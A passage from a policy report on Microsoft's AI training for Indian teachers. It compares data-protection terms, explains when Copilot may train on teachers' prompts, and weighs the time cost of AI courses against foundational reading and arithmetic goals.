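| Report of a data breach | Within 72 hours | From May 2027, promptly to those affected, with details to the board within 72 hours |
| Right to export data and switch supplier | In the contract | Depends on what the school or state negotiates |
| Ban on companion chatbots | In the contract | No specific ban |
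| Enforcement | District can end the agreement and seek damages | Data Protection Board, once it has members |

Whether Microsoft can train its AI on a teacher's conversations depends on which account she uses. Microsoft does not use prompts from school accounts to train the models behind Copilot, but in many countries it may use conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. A teacher whose school has never set up accounts will probably use her personal one. In Indian government schools, setting up school accounts may therefore protect privacy more than adding another training module on responsible AI.

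Microsoft has made one data promise specifically for India. It said that by the end of 2025 it would process prompts and responses from the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot inside the country "under normal operations". This could help a state that does not want its records sent abroad, but it does not limit what Microsoft or a school may do with the data.

An Indian state could make the ten American protections a condition of hosting the training. Microsoft has already written and accepted these terms for the United States, and it needs the Indian states' help to reach two million teachers.

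### Should reading and arithmetic come first?

The 2024 ASER survey found that only about half of rural children in Class 5 could read a Class 2 text, and fewer than a third could do simple division. The government's NIPUN Bharat mission aims to get every child reading and counting properly by the end of Class 3. Its deadline is the 2026–27 school year, the same year CBSE introduced its new curriculum, so primary teachers have been asked to work towards that goal and teach the new curriculum at the same time.

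The financial part of this objection is the weaker one, because Microsoft is paying for its own courses and might not spend the savings on reading lessons if it cancelled them. But states have to pay for devices, connections and any licences, and they could spend that money on books or teaching assistants instead.

The time training takes from teachers is a valid objection, though its strength depends on the length of the course. If Indian teachers saved as much planning time as those in the English trials, 25 to 49 minutes a week, they would recover the time spent on an hour-long course within three weeks. Three six-hour days of training would take 22 to 43 weeks to recover, which for some teachers is more than a school year. Teachers who stopped using the tool after a week, as many did in Karnataka, would not recover the time.

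The objection is strongest for teachers of the youngest classes. CBSE's plan does not require them to teach AI, and there is much better evidence for grouping children by reading level, as Pratham did in Haryana, than for AI-written lesson plans. A Class 2 teacher with three free days would do better to learn the grouping method. A short AI course is probably worth the time for a Class 9 physics teacher who writes all her own worksheets.
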